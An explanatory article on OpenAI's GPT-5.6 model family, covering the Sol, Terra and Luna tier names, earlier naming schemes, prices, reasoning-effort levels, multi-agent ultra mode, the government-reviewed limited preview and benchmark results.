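# The Sol, Terra and Luna tiers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family

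## What are Sol, Terra and Luna?

Sol, Terra and Luna are the three models that make up GPT-5.6, a family of large language models from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. A large language model is a program that has learned to continue and answer text by training on an enormous amount of it. People use them to write, program, analyse documents and, increasingly, carry out whole jobs on a computer. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026 and to everyone else on 9 July. A GPT-6 generation has since followed, with a model called Astra placed above Sol.

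In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI described Sol as its flagship, Terra as a balanced model for everyday work, and Luna as a fast and affordable model. It said Terra was roughly equal to GPT-5.5, its previous model, at half the price. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends that developers use Sol for the highest capability, Terra for strong performance at a lower price, and Luna for large volumes of work where efficiency matters.

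### The naming rule

OpenAI introduced a new naming scheme with this family. The number marks the generation, and Sol, Terra and Luna mark what OpenAI, in *GPT‑5.6* (2026), called "durable capability tiers that can advance on their own cadence". Each tier is a level of ability, speed and price that is meant to outlast any one model. GPT-5.6 Luna is the generation 5.6 model in the Luna tier, and OpenAI can release a newer Luna without updating Sol. Under the older scheme, the main model had a bare number and smaller ones took a suffix, as in GPT-5.4 nano.

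A higher number therefore means a newer model but not necessarily a stronger one, since a later Luna could be weaker than an earlier Sol. Developers who specify only "gpt-5.6" get Sol, the most expensive of the three.

The full name does not quite identify the model, either. On 6 August 2026, four weeks after the public release, OpenAI put updated versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT. It left the July versions running in Codex, its product for programming, and in ChatGPT Work, its product for office tasks. Terra got no update that day, so the tiers did change separately, as the rule allows. The July and August versions both kept the number 5.6. *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026), the system card, or safety report, that OpenAI published with the update, distinguishes them by month. A test result for "GPT-5.6 Sol" from after that date therefore needs to be labelled with the version's month.

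### Tokens, effort and other basic terms

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are often only part of a word. As a rule of thumb, 100 tokens come to about 75 words of English. OpenAI charges developers by the token, and charges more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. At launch, a million input tokens cost $5 on Sol, $2.50 on Terra and $1 on Luna. OpenAI has since lowered all three prices.

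Most people use the models in ChatGPT, where they type a message and read the reply. Developers mostly use the API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to a model they choose and get text back. For example, a shop's software could automatically send thousands of customer emails a day to Luna, with an instruction to label each one a complaint, an order or a question.

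A model's context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that it can process at once. The developer's instructions, any attached documents, the conversation so far and the model's answer must all fit inside it.

OpenAI trains these models to produce a long internal chain of thought before they reply, in which they try different approaches and catch some of their own mistakes. The reasoning effort setting controls how much of this they do. The levels for GPT-5.6 are none, low, medium (the default), high, xhigh and max. Higher effort usually means a longer wait and more tokens to pay for. The setting is separate from the choice of tier, so a developer can run Luna at max or Sol at low, and it is not obvious in advance which will do better on a given job. For the same reason, a single score for "Terra" does not mean much without the effort level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports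 many results as curves across effort levels instead of single scores.

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Given a bug report, a coding agent opens the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads what failed and tries again. Each file and test result it reads takes up room in the context window, which is one reason developers care how large the window is. GPT-5.6 also introduced a setting called ultra, which runs several agents in parallel on one task, four by default.

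A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Terminal-Bench 2.1, which OpenAI cited for Sol from the first day, consists of jobs that a programmer would do by typing commands, and success takes planning and repeated attempts. Scores depend on the effort level, the tools available to the model, and who runs the test. OpenAI ran many of the GPT-5.6 tests itself.

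### From limited preview to general release

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in two steps at the US government's request. Earlier in June 2026, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order that let federal agencies examine the most advanced AI systems for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary, and officials were still working out the procedure when GPT-5.6 was ready. That same month, OpenAI's rival Anthropic had taken its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after a government directive barred foreign nationals from using them. Officials feared that models so good at finding software flaws would help attackers as well as defenders.

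According to Quartz (2026), the request to OpenAI came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Quartz also cited an unnamed source as saying that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those of Mythos 5. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the release with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on Wednesday 24 June, and the limited preview began that Friday.

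During the preview, the models were available only through the API and Codex, not in ChatGPT, and only to organisations that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI described these as a small group of trusted partners but didn't say how many there were or name them. ABC News reported roughly 20 customers in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), an Associated Press story. Quartz, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, gave the number as 20 and added that Amazon's cloud platform Bedrock would be one way to access the models.

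OpenAI's statements differ on how much say the government had over the list. In public, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean little more than sending the list. In a memo to employees quoted by Quartz, Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer", which implies that it could also refuse. The memo is probably the better guide, because Altman was explaining to staff how the launch would work, and the Associated Press also wrote of customers whom the administration had approved.

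OpenAI went along with this but objected to it in the same announcement. It did not want such a process to become the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks. It accepted the delay as a short-term step and the surest route to a wide release within weeks, and it hoped to help design a repeatable procedure for later models. OpenAI also wanted to use the preview to find out whether its new safeguards would interfere with legitimate work.

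Altman had hoped for a public release a couple of weeks after the preview, and it came after 13 days. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* quotes him as saying that the company made "many changes" after a back and forth with the administration, but doesn't list them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), from 26 June, opens with five main points about the models' safety. The 9 July edition adds a sixth, that OpenAI was taking a more conservative approach, with safeguards on Sol that block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those on previous models. This may be one of the changes Altman meant.

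On 9 July OpenAI began releasing all three models in ChatGPT, Codex and the API, allowing 24 hours for the rollout to reach everyone. The available tier depended on the product and the subscription. For instance, free-plan users got Terra in ChatGPT Work and Codex. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, gives 13 July as Terra's launch date on its platform.

### What the three models have in common

The three models have nearly identical published specifications. Each accepts text and images, returns text, and can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response. Each has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, which is close to 800,000 words by the rule of thumb above, or several long novels. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists the same context window and maximum output for all three, and Microsoft, which sells Terra through its own cloud, gives matching figures for that model.

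A developer can send at most 922,000 tokens in one request, which equals the 1,050,000-token window minus the 128,000 tokens reserved for the answer. OpenAI lists this limit in its developer pages for the flagship, *GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the cheapest model, *GPT-5.6 Luna*. Agentpedia, a secondary site that checked OpenAI's pages at the end of July, reported the same limit for Terra.

Sol and Luna also have the same knowledge cutoff, 16 February 2026, when their training data ends. For anything later, they depend on what a user supplies or a web search finds. Both can use the same tools through the API, including web search, a command line and control of a computer's screen. They can produce images only by calling a separate tool. OpenAI does not let customers fine-tune either model, or train it further on their own examples.

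A developer can therefore move a job from Sol to Luna by changing little more than the model's name in the request, and the documents can stay the same size. The context window only limits how much text fits, and the two models differ in how well they use that text. On one of the tests that OpenAI published on 9 July 2026, which used inputs of between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, Sol scored 91.5% and Luna 41.3%.

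By early December 2026, OpenAI's *Compare models* page listed two newer models at the top. Both had the same context window and maximum output as the GPT-5.6 family, but their training data runs later, to 18 May for one and 1 June for the other.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has published a lot about the three models' capabilities but very little about how they are built. It has not given their sizes, which are usually measured in parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The training section of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* is only three paragraphs long and describes GPT-5.6 as a whole, without distinguishing between the tiers. It covers the broad kinds of data used (public internet text, material from partners, and material from users and paid trainers), the filtering of that data, and the use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results,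 to teach the models to reason.

A few passing remarks show that Sol is larger than Terra and Luna. In the same card, OpenAI refers to "the smaller Terra and Luna models" when comparing them with its larger ones, and the August card has a similar remark about Luna's size. How much larger Sol is remains unknown, and the prices are a poor guide because a company can set a price for many reasons besides what a model costs to run.

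OpenAI also has not explained how it made the smaller models. One common method is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model picks up much of the large one's behaviour and costs far less to run. OpenAI may have distilled Terra and Luna from Sol, or it may equally have trained each of them separately on much the same data. Sol and Luna have the same knowledge cutoff, which is consistent with either method.

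A commenter on *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, the announcement on OpenAI's developer forum, reasoned from the launch prices that Sol might outperform Terra because it does about twice as much computation per answer. OpenAI describes Terra as a smaller model, which is evidence against this being the whole explanation.

Techzine wrote in *GPT-5.6 now widely available* that GPT-5.6 was "reportedly" the last model to use OpenAI's current architecture and pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, but gave no source. Even if correct, this claim would only link GPT-5.6 to OpenAI's earlier models and would not explain how Sol, Terra and Luna relate to one another.

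## How had OpenAI divided its models before?

OpenAI has sold large and small versions of its models since GPT-3 in 2020, and it has changed how it names them every year or two. At different times, the names have indicated a model's size, whether it reasoned before answering, how much computing it used for a reply, or the kind of work it was built for. By spring 2026, OpenAI was using all four kinds of label at once.

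### From Ada and Davinci to mini and nano

GPT-3 came in four sizes, which OpenAI called engines: Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. The names allude to Ada Lovelace, Charles Babbage, Marie Curie and Leonardo da Vinci. Their initials run from A to D in order of increasing ability, so developers who noticed the pattern could rank the engines without looking them up. Ada was the fastest and cheapest, and Davinci was the most capable.

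The Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci engines are the nearest precedent for Sol, Terra and Luna, since they too had proper names with an order behind them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Models*, the catalogue of its API offerings, listed only two of their descendants, babbage-002, which replaced Ada and Babbage, and davinci-002, which replaced Curie and Davinci. No GPT-4 model in the catalogue has a name of this kind.

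OpenAI turned instead to suffixes. "Turbo", as in GPT-4 Turbo, suggested speed. The "o" in GPT-4o stood for "omni", because the model handled sound and images as well as text. "Mini", as in GPT-4o mini, meant a smaller and cheaper version. On 14 April 2025, OpenAI added a third size, nano, when it released GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano together. It therefore had a large, a middle and a small model under one version number almost fifteen months before the public release of GPT-5.6.

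### A separate line for reasoning, then a router

Alongside the GPT models, OpenAI had a second line, the o-series, for models that reason before they answer. It began with o1 in 2024 and had its own numbers and suffixes. The catalogue lists o1-mini as a small alternative to o1, and o1-pro as a version of o1 that uses more computing for each response. There was no o2 and no full-size o4.

By spring 2025 the two lines were hard to tell apart by name. GPT-4o and o4-mini were unrelated models, but their names differed mainly in the order of two characters. The o4-mini model was smaller than o3 despite its higher number. GPT-4.1 came out after o1, and OpenAI still describes it as its smartest model without reasoning. A newcomer could not have guessed that from the number.

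Altman had complained that choosing a model in ChatGPT was too complicated, and GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, was supposed to make the choice unnecessary. In ChatGPT, it combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picked between them for each message. The choice depended on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, whether the answer would need tools, and any explicit request from the user to think hard. The API had no router, so developers chose GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano and set the reasoning effort themselves.

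The router broke for part of its first day, and Altman said afterwards that the fault had made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. Users complained of uneven answers. Some had used different models for different purposes and were angry that the older ones had vanished from ChatGPT. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. The GPT-5.6 lineup looks like a partial retreat from the router, because in ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI once again asked paying users to pick a model by name.

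### Instant, Thinking and Pro

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, it named the two versions after the main options the router had been choosing between. GPT-5.1 Instant was for quick replies and GPT-5.1 Thinking was for problems that needed reasoning. GPT-5.1 Pro followed a week later. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025 in Instant, Thinking and Pro versions, and Pro used the most time and computing power on an answer.

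These labels described how a model worked on a question rather than its size, so OpenAI kept mini and nano alongside them. It also had a Codex line for programming, whose variants included GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for long-running tasks. In GPT-5.6, "max" names an effort level instead.

The same model could also have different names in ChatGPT and the API. GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT, for example, is listed in the API catalogue as GPT-5.3 Chat. The catalogue has 23 entries from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and some of their descriptions conflict. In August 2026 OpenAI still called GPT-5.1 the best model for coding and agentic tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex its most intelligent coding model, and GPT-5.3-Codex the most capable agentic coding model to date. A developer comparing the entries would have had trouble choosing between them, though the top of the page recommended the GPT-5.6 models.

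### GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 in Thinking and Pro versions, for paying users only. GPT-5.4 mini and nano arrived twelve days later. Free users could use mini, while nano was available only through the API. In *GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) listed the prices per million tokens as $2.50 for input and $15 for output on GPT-5.4, $0.75 and $4.50 on mini, and $0.20 and $1.25 on nano.

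The small models were meant partly for handling subtasks from the large one. The Decoder's *OpenAI ships GPT-5.4 mini and nano* describes how, in Codex, GPT-5.4 plans and coordinates a job and hands the simpler parts to GPT-5.4 mini. The small models had also become much more expensive. GPT-5 mini had cost $0.25 for input and $2 for output, according to Neowin, so mini's input price had tripled and its output price had more than doubled. Nano's input price had quadrupled.

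In return, developers got better models. Willison noted that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.4 nano at its highest reasoning effort beat the older GPT-5 mini. But the small models were still far behind the flagship on some work. The Decoder reported that on a test of finding particular passages in a very long conversation, with inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 79.3%, GPT-5.4 mini 33.6% and nano 33.1%. The two small models also had a context window of 400,000 tokens, well under half of what all three GPT-5.6 models have.

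GPT-5.5 followed on 23 April 2026, again in Thinking and Pro versions, and reached the API a day later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) listed its price as $5 for input and $30 for output, double that of GPT-5.4. OpenAI argued that the model was more intelligent and used fewer tokens, which would offset some of the increase. GPT-5.5 Pro cost $30 for input and $180 for output, six times as much as the standard model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Pro* page lists it as a separate API model with its own effort settings (medium, high and xhigh). Some requests could take several minutes.

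OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May and made it ChatGPT's default model. It replaced GPT-5.3 Instant, as there had been no Instant version of GPT-5.4. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s new GPT-5.5 Instant makes ChatGPT smarter* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not explain the jump. The catalogue also has no GPT-5.5 mini or nano, so the small models stayed at 5.4 while the flagship moved to 5.5. OpenAI announced in June that its tiers could advance at their own pace, which was already partly its practice.

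### The new tiers beside the old models

On its developer pages, OpenAI matches Sol with the earlier GPT-5 models that had no suffix, and Luna with nano. Box, a cloud storage company that offers OpenAI's models to its customers, repeats OpenAI's description of Terra as roughly equivalent to mini. The table follows this matching and uses the most recent earlier model of each kind. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, input first and output second.

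| GPT-5.6 model, 9 July 2026 | Launch price | Nearest predecessor | Released | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | $5 / $30 | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | $5 / $30 |
| Terra | $2.50 / $15 | GPT-5.4 mini | 17 March 2026 | $0.75 / $4.50 |
| Luna | $1 / $6 | GPT-5.4 nano | 17 March 2026 | $0.20 / $1.25 |
| Any of the three in pro mode | That model's usual rate, with more tokens to pay for | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | $30 / $180 |

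Sol therefore launched at GPT-5.5's price, Terra at half of it and Luna at a fifth. But developers who moved from GPT-5.4 mini to Terra, as the matching suggests, paid more than three times as much per token, and those who moved from GPT-5.4 nano to Luna paid about five times as much. By price, Terra's closest predecessor is the full GPT-5.4, which cost the same. Luna cost a third more than GPT-5.4 mini, as ndurner also noted in the newsletter post *GPT 5.6 release*.

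OpenAI accurately describes Terra as half the price of GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 was the old flagship. The lower price helped GPT-5.5 users who found Terra good enough, but it mattered little to people already using a mini model. Luna's input price has since fallen to $0.20, which is what GPT-5.4 nano had cost.

On the long-conversation test, too, Terra seems only loosely comparable to mini and performs more like a slightly weaker flagship. In July 2026, OpenAI reported scores of 89.6% for Terra and 91.5% for Sol, using inputs twice as long as those in the GPT-5.4 comparison, where GPT-5.4 mini had scored less than half as much as GPT-5.4. Luna is much more like the old small models, with less than half of Sol's score. This is only one test, and it may favor Terra.

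### What GPT-5.6 changed

OpenAI had already divided GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 into a large, a middle and a small model. The day after the GPT-5.6 preview began, a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng called the three new names a repackaging of layers the industry already knew well. It added that the names did not matter much as long as the models were cheap and useful.

OpenAI released all the sizes of GPT-5.6 together, as it had with GPT-4.1 and with GPT-5 in the API. In the winter and spring after GPT-5, it released the small versions of GPT-5.4 later than the full model and released no small version of GPT-5.5. Before GPT-5.6 came out, a developer who wanted the newest small model in June 2026 had to use one from the GPT-5.4 generation.

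Giving the flagship its own name was a bigger change. OpenAI had already used "mini" across several generations, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.4 mini, but the main model had only ever had a number. "GPT-5.5" could therefore mean either the generation or its largest model. With the name "Sol", OpenAI can refer to the top model separately from the generation. At least two of the names have carried over to a later generation, as a later OpenAI price list includes GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but no GPT-6 Terra.

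OpenAI also took more of the reasoning settings out of the model names. Developers had been able to adjust effort separately since GPT-5, so the main change in the API was to Pro. Through GPT-5.5, developers who wanted Pro called a different model at a much higher price. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI tells them to keep their chosen model and switch on pro mode, which makes the model do more work before giving a single final answer. Pro mode works with Sol, Terra and Luna at any of their effort levels.

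OpenAI also changed the billing, and now charges for all the tokens that pro mode uses at the chosen model's standard rate. At launch prices, a request to Sol in pro mode would have cost as much as the same request to GPT-5.5 Pro only if it used six times as many billable tokens. The number of tokens varies with the task, and OpenAI recommends measuring cost and quality in both modes before adopting pro mode. Pro mode also takes longer, so OpenAI advises against it for routine or urgent work.

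### Are the new names clearer?

OpenAI said it wanted to give people "clearer choices across intelligence, speed, and cost". Analytics Vidhya's *GPT-5.6 Is Here* agreed that the change would be big for any programmer who had tried to keep track of o3, o4-mini, GPT-4 Turbo and 4o at once. That is a fair criticism of the old names, and GPT-5.6 users have no second series to learn.

But OpenAI had already cleared up the worst of that confusion by merging the o-series into GPT-5. In the API, the names Sol, Terra and Luna replaced GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, which were fairly easy to follow despite the mismatched numbers. Most people can guess that a mini model is smaller than one without a suffix, but nobody can guess from the word "Terra" alone that it is the middle model of three. The new names are Latin for Sun, Earth and Moon, which run from largest to smallest, though that is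 little help to someone who sees "gpt-5.6-terra" in code and has never heard of the other two. OpenAI itself uses the old labels to explain the new ones to developers.

One argument for the new names is that "mini" indicated only a model's size relative to others of its generation. GPT-5.4 mini cost three times as much for input as GPT-5 mini and was considerably better. The word would also have been an awkward label for Terra, which OpenAI was presenting as roughly equal to its previous flagship. This may be partly why OpenAI dropped it, though the company has not said so.

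Some of the old vocabulary also survived. One user in the *Introducing GPT-5.6 series* thread on OpenAI's developer forum liked the new names for their personality and wondered whether the Pro model would be called Nova. In July it turned out to be GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which Pro and Enterprise subscribers could select in ChatGPT. By then, "Pro" was also the name of a ChatGPT subscription and a mode in the API. The August catalogue still refers to an Instant model in ChatGPT and lists a fourth GPT-5.6 entry, GPT-5.6 Cyber, whose suffix describes its purpose in the old way.

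Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, complained instead that there were too many options. He multiplied the three models by six effort levels (counting ultra as one), two speeds and two products, Work and Codex, and got 72 configurations. Most people will already know whether they want Work or Codex, but leaving out that choice still gives 36. Raschka also thought that Luna at extra-high effort might be better and cheaper than Sol at medium. If so, a higher tier doesn't always give better results.

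According to Raschka, the tiers roughly correspond to how much computing OpenAI used to train a model, and the effort settings to how much the model uses for each answer. The o-series, Thinking and Pro had mixed the two, and GPT-5.6 mostly separates them. This makes the new scheme easier to reason about for people who understand the distinction, though "mini" made it easier to tell which model was the small one.

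### How rivals name their tiers

Anthropic and Google, OpenAI's two main American competitors, already kept the same tier names from one generation to the next. Anthropic calls its large, middle and small models Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. These names hint at size, much as Sun, Earth and Moon do, because a haiku is shorter than a sonnet and an opus sounds substantial, though it can be any length. Google uses Pro for its larger Gemini models, Flash for the faster and cheaper ones, and Flash-Lite for the tier below Flash. In March 2026 TechInformed compared how the three companies described their small models and found that they all promoted them in much the same way, as fast, inexpensive and suited to bulk work.

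GPT-5.6's launch prices were close to Anthropic's. In Willison's March list, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 for input and $25 for output, compared with $5 and $30 for Sol in July. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 and $15, compared with $2.50 and $15 for Terra. TechInformed gave Haiku 4.5's input price as $1, the same as Luna's. Prices per token allow only a rough comparison, because models can use very different numbers of tokens on the same job.

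Both rivals also let their tiers advance separately before OpenAI adopted this as a rule. Anthropic's Haiku was still at 4.5 when Opus and Sonnet had reached 4.6. The results that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 included two Google models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, the newer Flash scored 50.2 and the older Pro 46.5, so Pro was not always the stronger choice on that index.

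## What is each tier meant for, and what do the effort settings add?

OpenAI meant Sol for long jobs where it is unclear how to reach the answer, Terra for everyday work that needs some judgement, and Luna for very large numbers of simple jobs. After picking a model, users choose how much it should reason and, with some settings, whether several agents should share the job. These settings can change the bill more than the choice of model does.

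### Work for Sol, Terra and Luna

On its developer pages, OpenAI describes Sol as a model for complex professional work. The developer forum announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, mentions agents that reason over large codebases, debug multi-step failures, do research or help defend computer systems. In jobs like these, it's usually unclear at the start which files or sources will matter, and an early mistake can waste a lot of later work.

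AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) lists Luna's uses as content processing, classification, customer-service automation and routine implementation (writing code to a clear specification). OpenAI adds large-scale document analysis.

Terra's purpose is less clear, because AWS and OpenAI both describe it mainly as the tier between Sol and Luna. AWS recommends it for everyday production work that needs more sophisticated reasoning than Luna's tasks do. In its Codex documentation, OpenAI suggests Terra for quick scans of code and for the lighter parts of a job that a stronger model is running.

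The small models can also do one step of a larger job. OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (13 August 2026) gives the example of a legal software company that has to read handwritten memos before an agent can analyse them. Terra or Luna can extract the text, leaving only the analysis for a more expensive model. In the same guide, an engineer at Hypha, a company that builds agents, reports that Luna kept 98% of GPT-5.5's accuracy at extracting information from documents, at one-eighteenth of the cost. OpenAI chose this testimonial, which doesn't give either model's accuracy, so it shows only that Luna was nearly as accurate as GPT-5.5 on Hypha's documents.

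OpenAI also compared the two models on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts by searching the web. With both at extra-high effort, GPT-5.5 scored 84.36% at a total cost of $33.27 and Luna scored 84.04% for $1.33. OpenAI dates Luna's result to its launch, but the cost looks too low for launch prices. When Luna launched, its tokens cost one-fifth as much as GPT-5.5's, and OpenAI cut that to one twenty-fifth on 30 July. Luna's total cost in the test was also one twenty-fifth of GPT-5.5's. The $1.33 may already include the price cut, or Luna may have used far fewer tokens.

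These recommendations date from summer 2026. By October, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* recommended GPT-6 Astra for the most demanding work and GPT-6.1 Sol as the balanced choice, much as OpenAI had once presented Terra. Luna was still recommended for focused, high-volume tasks.

### A coding job divided between Sol and Luna

A single job can contain both uncertain and routine work. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (30 July 2026) describes a coding workflow in which Sol resolves the uncertainty and writes a plan. Luna then makes the specified changes, writes and runs the tests, and evaluates the results.

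Suppose an online shop occasionally charges a customer twice and nobody knows why. Sol would read the payment code and logs, check several explanations, and perhaps discover that the shop resends a payment request whenever the bank is slow to reply. It would then write a plan to give every payment a unique identifier, reject duplicates, and test the fix with a late reply from the bank. The plan would also name the four files to change. Luna would make the edits, run the tests and fix any failures. This routine work would use most of the remaining tokens, at Luna's lower price.

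This arrangement depends on Sol's plan being right. If Sol misdiagnoses the problem, Luna may carry out the plan, write tests based on it and pass them all while the shop still charges people twice. In OpenAI's example, Luna also evaluates the results, which saves money but means that no stronger model checks the finished work. A team could send the final change back to Sol for review, or tell Luna to stop if it encounters something the plan doesn't cover. OpenAI published no test results for this division of labour and said that other workflows might need a different balance.

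In Codex, users can set the model and effort level for each subagent, an agent that takes on part of another agent's job. By default, a subagent uses the same model and effort level as the agent that created it. In the API, a developer's software can ask Sol for a plan, then send that plan to Luna in a new request. According to OpenAI, the three GPT-5.6 models can reuse one another's stored reasoning, so Luna can also start with the reasoning behind Sol's plan. Reasoning doesn't carry over between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

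### Finding out where the larger model is worth paying for

OpenAI advises businesses to decide what result and quality they need, and then to use evaluations, which are benchmarks built from their own work, to find the steps where a stronger model makes a real difference.

A company that sorts customer emails could take 500 old ones that its staff have already labelled, run them through Luna, Terra and Sol with the same instructions, and record each model's mistakes, time and token use. If Luna does as well as Sol, the company should use Luna. If Sol does better, the choice depends on what a mistake costs. For example, if Sol costs two cents more per email and makes one fewer mistake in every hundred, the company pays $2 to avoid each mistake. That is worthwhile if a misplaced complaint takes $20 of staff time to sort out, but not if it takes 50 cents.

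In practice the answer is often less clear. A difference of one mistake per hundred emails is only five emails in a sample of 500, which could easily be chance. Rare but serious mistakes may not turn up in the sample. The result also goes out of date whenever OpenAI updates a model or changes a price, as it did with Luna three weeks after launch.

The company can test each step of a multi-step job separately, since Luna may be good enough for some steps but not others. It can choose an effort level the same way. OpenAI recommends comparing settings on representative tasks and checking whether the answers are correct and complete and contain the required evidence.

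### Effort levels from none to max

The effort setting guides how many reasoning tokens a model produces before and during its answer, but the models also adapt to the task and reason less about easy questions. A response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Developers can't read these tokens through the API, but OpenAI charges for them as output, and they take up room in the context window. If a developer sets the output limit too low, the model can reach it while still reasoning, in which case the developer pays for the reasoning and gets no answer. OpenAI suggests leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first trying these models.

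The table summarises OpenAI's advice on the six levels, mostly from the November 2026 version of its general guide to reasoning models.

| Effort level | Recommended use |
|---|---|
| none | Voice, quick lookups and classification, where speed matters most and reasoning doesn't help |
| low | Drafting, data analysis, customer support and coding to a clear plan |
| medium (default) | Coding agents, research, spreadsheets and slides |
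| high | Complex debugging, deep planning and long research |
| xhigh | Security reviews, code reviews and long jobs that nobody is waiting for |
| max | The hardest tasks, where quality matters more than time or cost |

ChatGPT Work calls the lowest setting Light and xhigh Extra High. OpenAI introduced max with GPT-5.6. It gives the model more time than xhigh to explore alternatives, run checks and revise its approach. OpenAI tells developers to compare max with xhigh before adopting max, and to use high or xhigh only when they have measured an improvement.

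On 9 July Willison showed how much the effort setting can add to the cost by asking all three models, at each of the six levels, for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle. The cheapest of the 18 pictures, from Luna at "none", cost 0.71 cents. The most expensive, from Sol at "max", cost 48.55 cents, about 68 times as much. Sol's price per token was five times Luna's, so the remaining factor of about 14 came from the extra tokens.

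More reasoning doesn't always produce a better answer. The AI research lead at Hex, a data analysis company, told OpenAI that GPT-5.6 gave its best results at low effort because it detected when data was missing and didn't follow bad leads. OpenAI also reported that Sol at low effort scored higher than GPT-5.5 at high effort on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks.

The names of the reasoning levels don't mean quite the same thing from one generation to the next. The Decoder's *OpenAI staffer maps out which of GPT-5.6 Sol's five reasoning levels fits* reports advice from Vaibhav Srivastav, an OpenAI employee, to start one level lower than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's developer guidance instead recommends testing both the old level and the one below it.

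### How ultra divides a task

At max, a single agent spends longer on a problem, while at ultra, several agents work on different parts of it at once. OpenAI announced both settings on 26 June. In ChatGPT Work, ultra uses the highest reasoning effort and can delegate work without being asked. At the other levels, users have to ask for parallel agents.

Developers can build something similar with multi-agent, a beta feature of OpenAI's API, and OpenAI says ultra in ChatGPT works the same way. According to OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a root agent receives the whole task, splits off independent parts and creates a subagent for each. The subagents work at the same time, each with its own context window, and report back. The root agent can send them further instructions or interrupt them, and it combines their results into one answer. By default, up to three subagents can be active alongside the root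 agent, for a total of four agents, which is also ultra's default.

OpenAI gives the example of reviewing a proposed change to a program. One subagent looks for errors in the logic, another for security problems and a third for missing tests. The root agent then removes duplicates, settles conflicts between the findings and returns a single prioritized list. Because each subagent has a separate context window, the details of the security check don't clutter the search for missing tests.

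Using four agents only helps when the work can be divided. If each step depends on the one before, three agents have to wait for the fourth. If they all need to edit the same file, their changes can conflict. OpenAI recommends a single agent in these cases and for small tasks.

The main cost is tokens, since the customer pays for each agent's separate reading and reasoning. Developers also give up some control, because subagents can create more subagents with no fixed limit on the total, and the API's usual cap on tool calls doesn't work with multi-agent. Messages between agents are encrypted, so developers can see which agent wrote to which but can't read the messages.

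All the agents in one of these API requests run on the same model, so a developer who wants Sol to direct several Lunas has to use separate requests. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning* reported that Sol and Terra supported ultra in Codex but Luna did not. If so, Raschka's count of 72 configurations was slightly too high.

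### One, four and sixteen agents

OpenAI tested the benefit of parallel agents on three benchmarks and published the results on 9 July 2026. The benchmarks were BrowseComp; Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work; and SEC-Bench Pro, in which a model must prove that a flaw in complex software is real by writing code that triggers it.

| Benchmark | Sol | Sol with ultra (four agents) | Gain in points |
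|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 90.4% | 92.2% | 1.8 |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 74.3% | 3.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 91.9% | 3.1 |

Ultra's gains look small partly because Sol alone already solved most of the tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, ultra removed more than a quarter of the remaining failures and added more than the 1.4 points gained by moving from Terra to Sol. The choice of tier mattered far more on SEC-Bench Pro, where Sol scored 13.5 points above Terra and ultra added another 3.1.

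OpenAI also ran 16 agents on BrowseComp and SEC-Bench Pro, but not on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It showed those results only in charts. Overall, it found that adding agents produced better results in less time on all three benchmarks.

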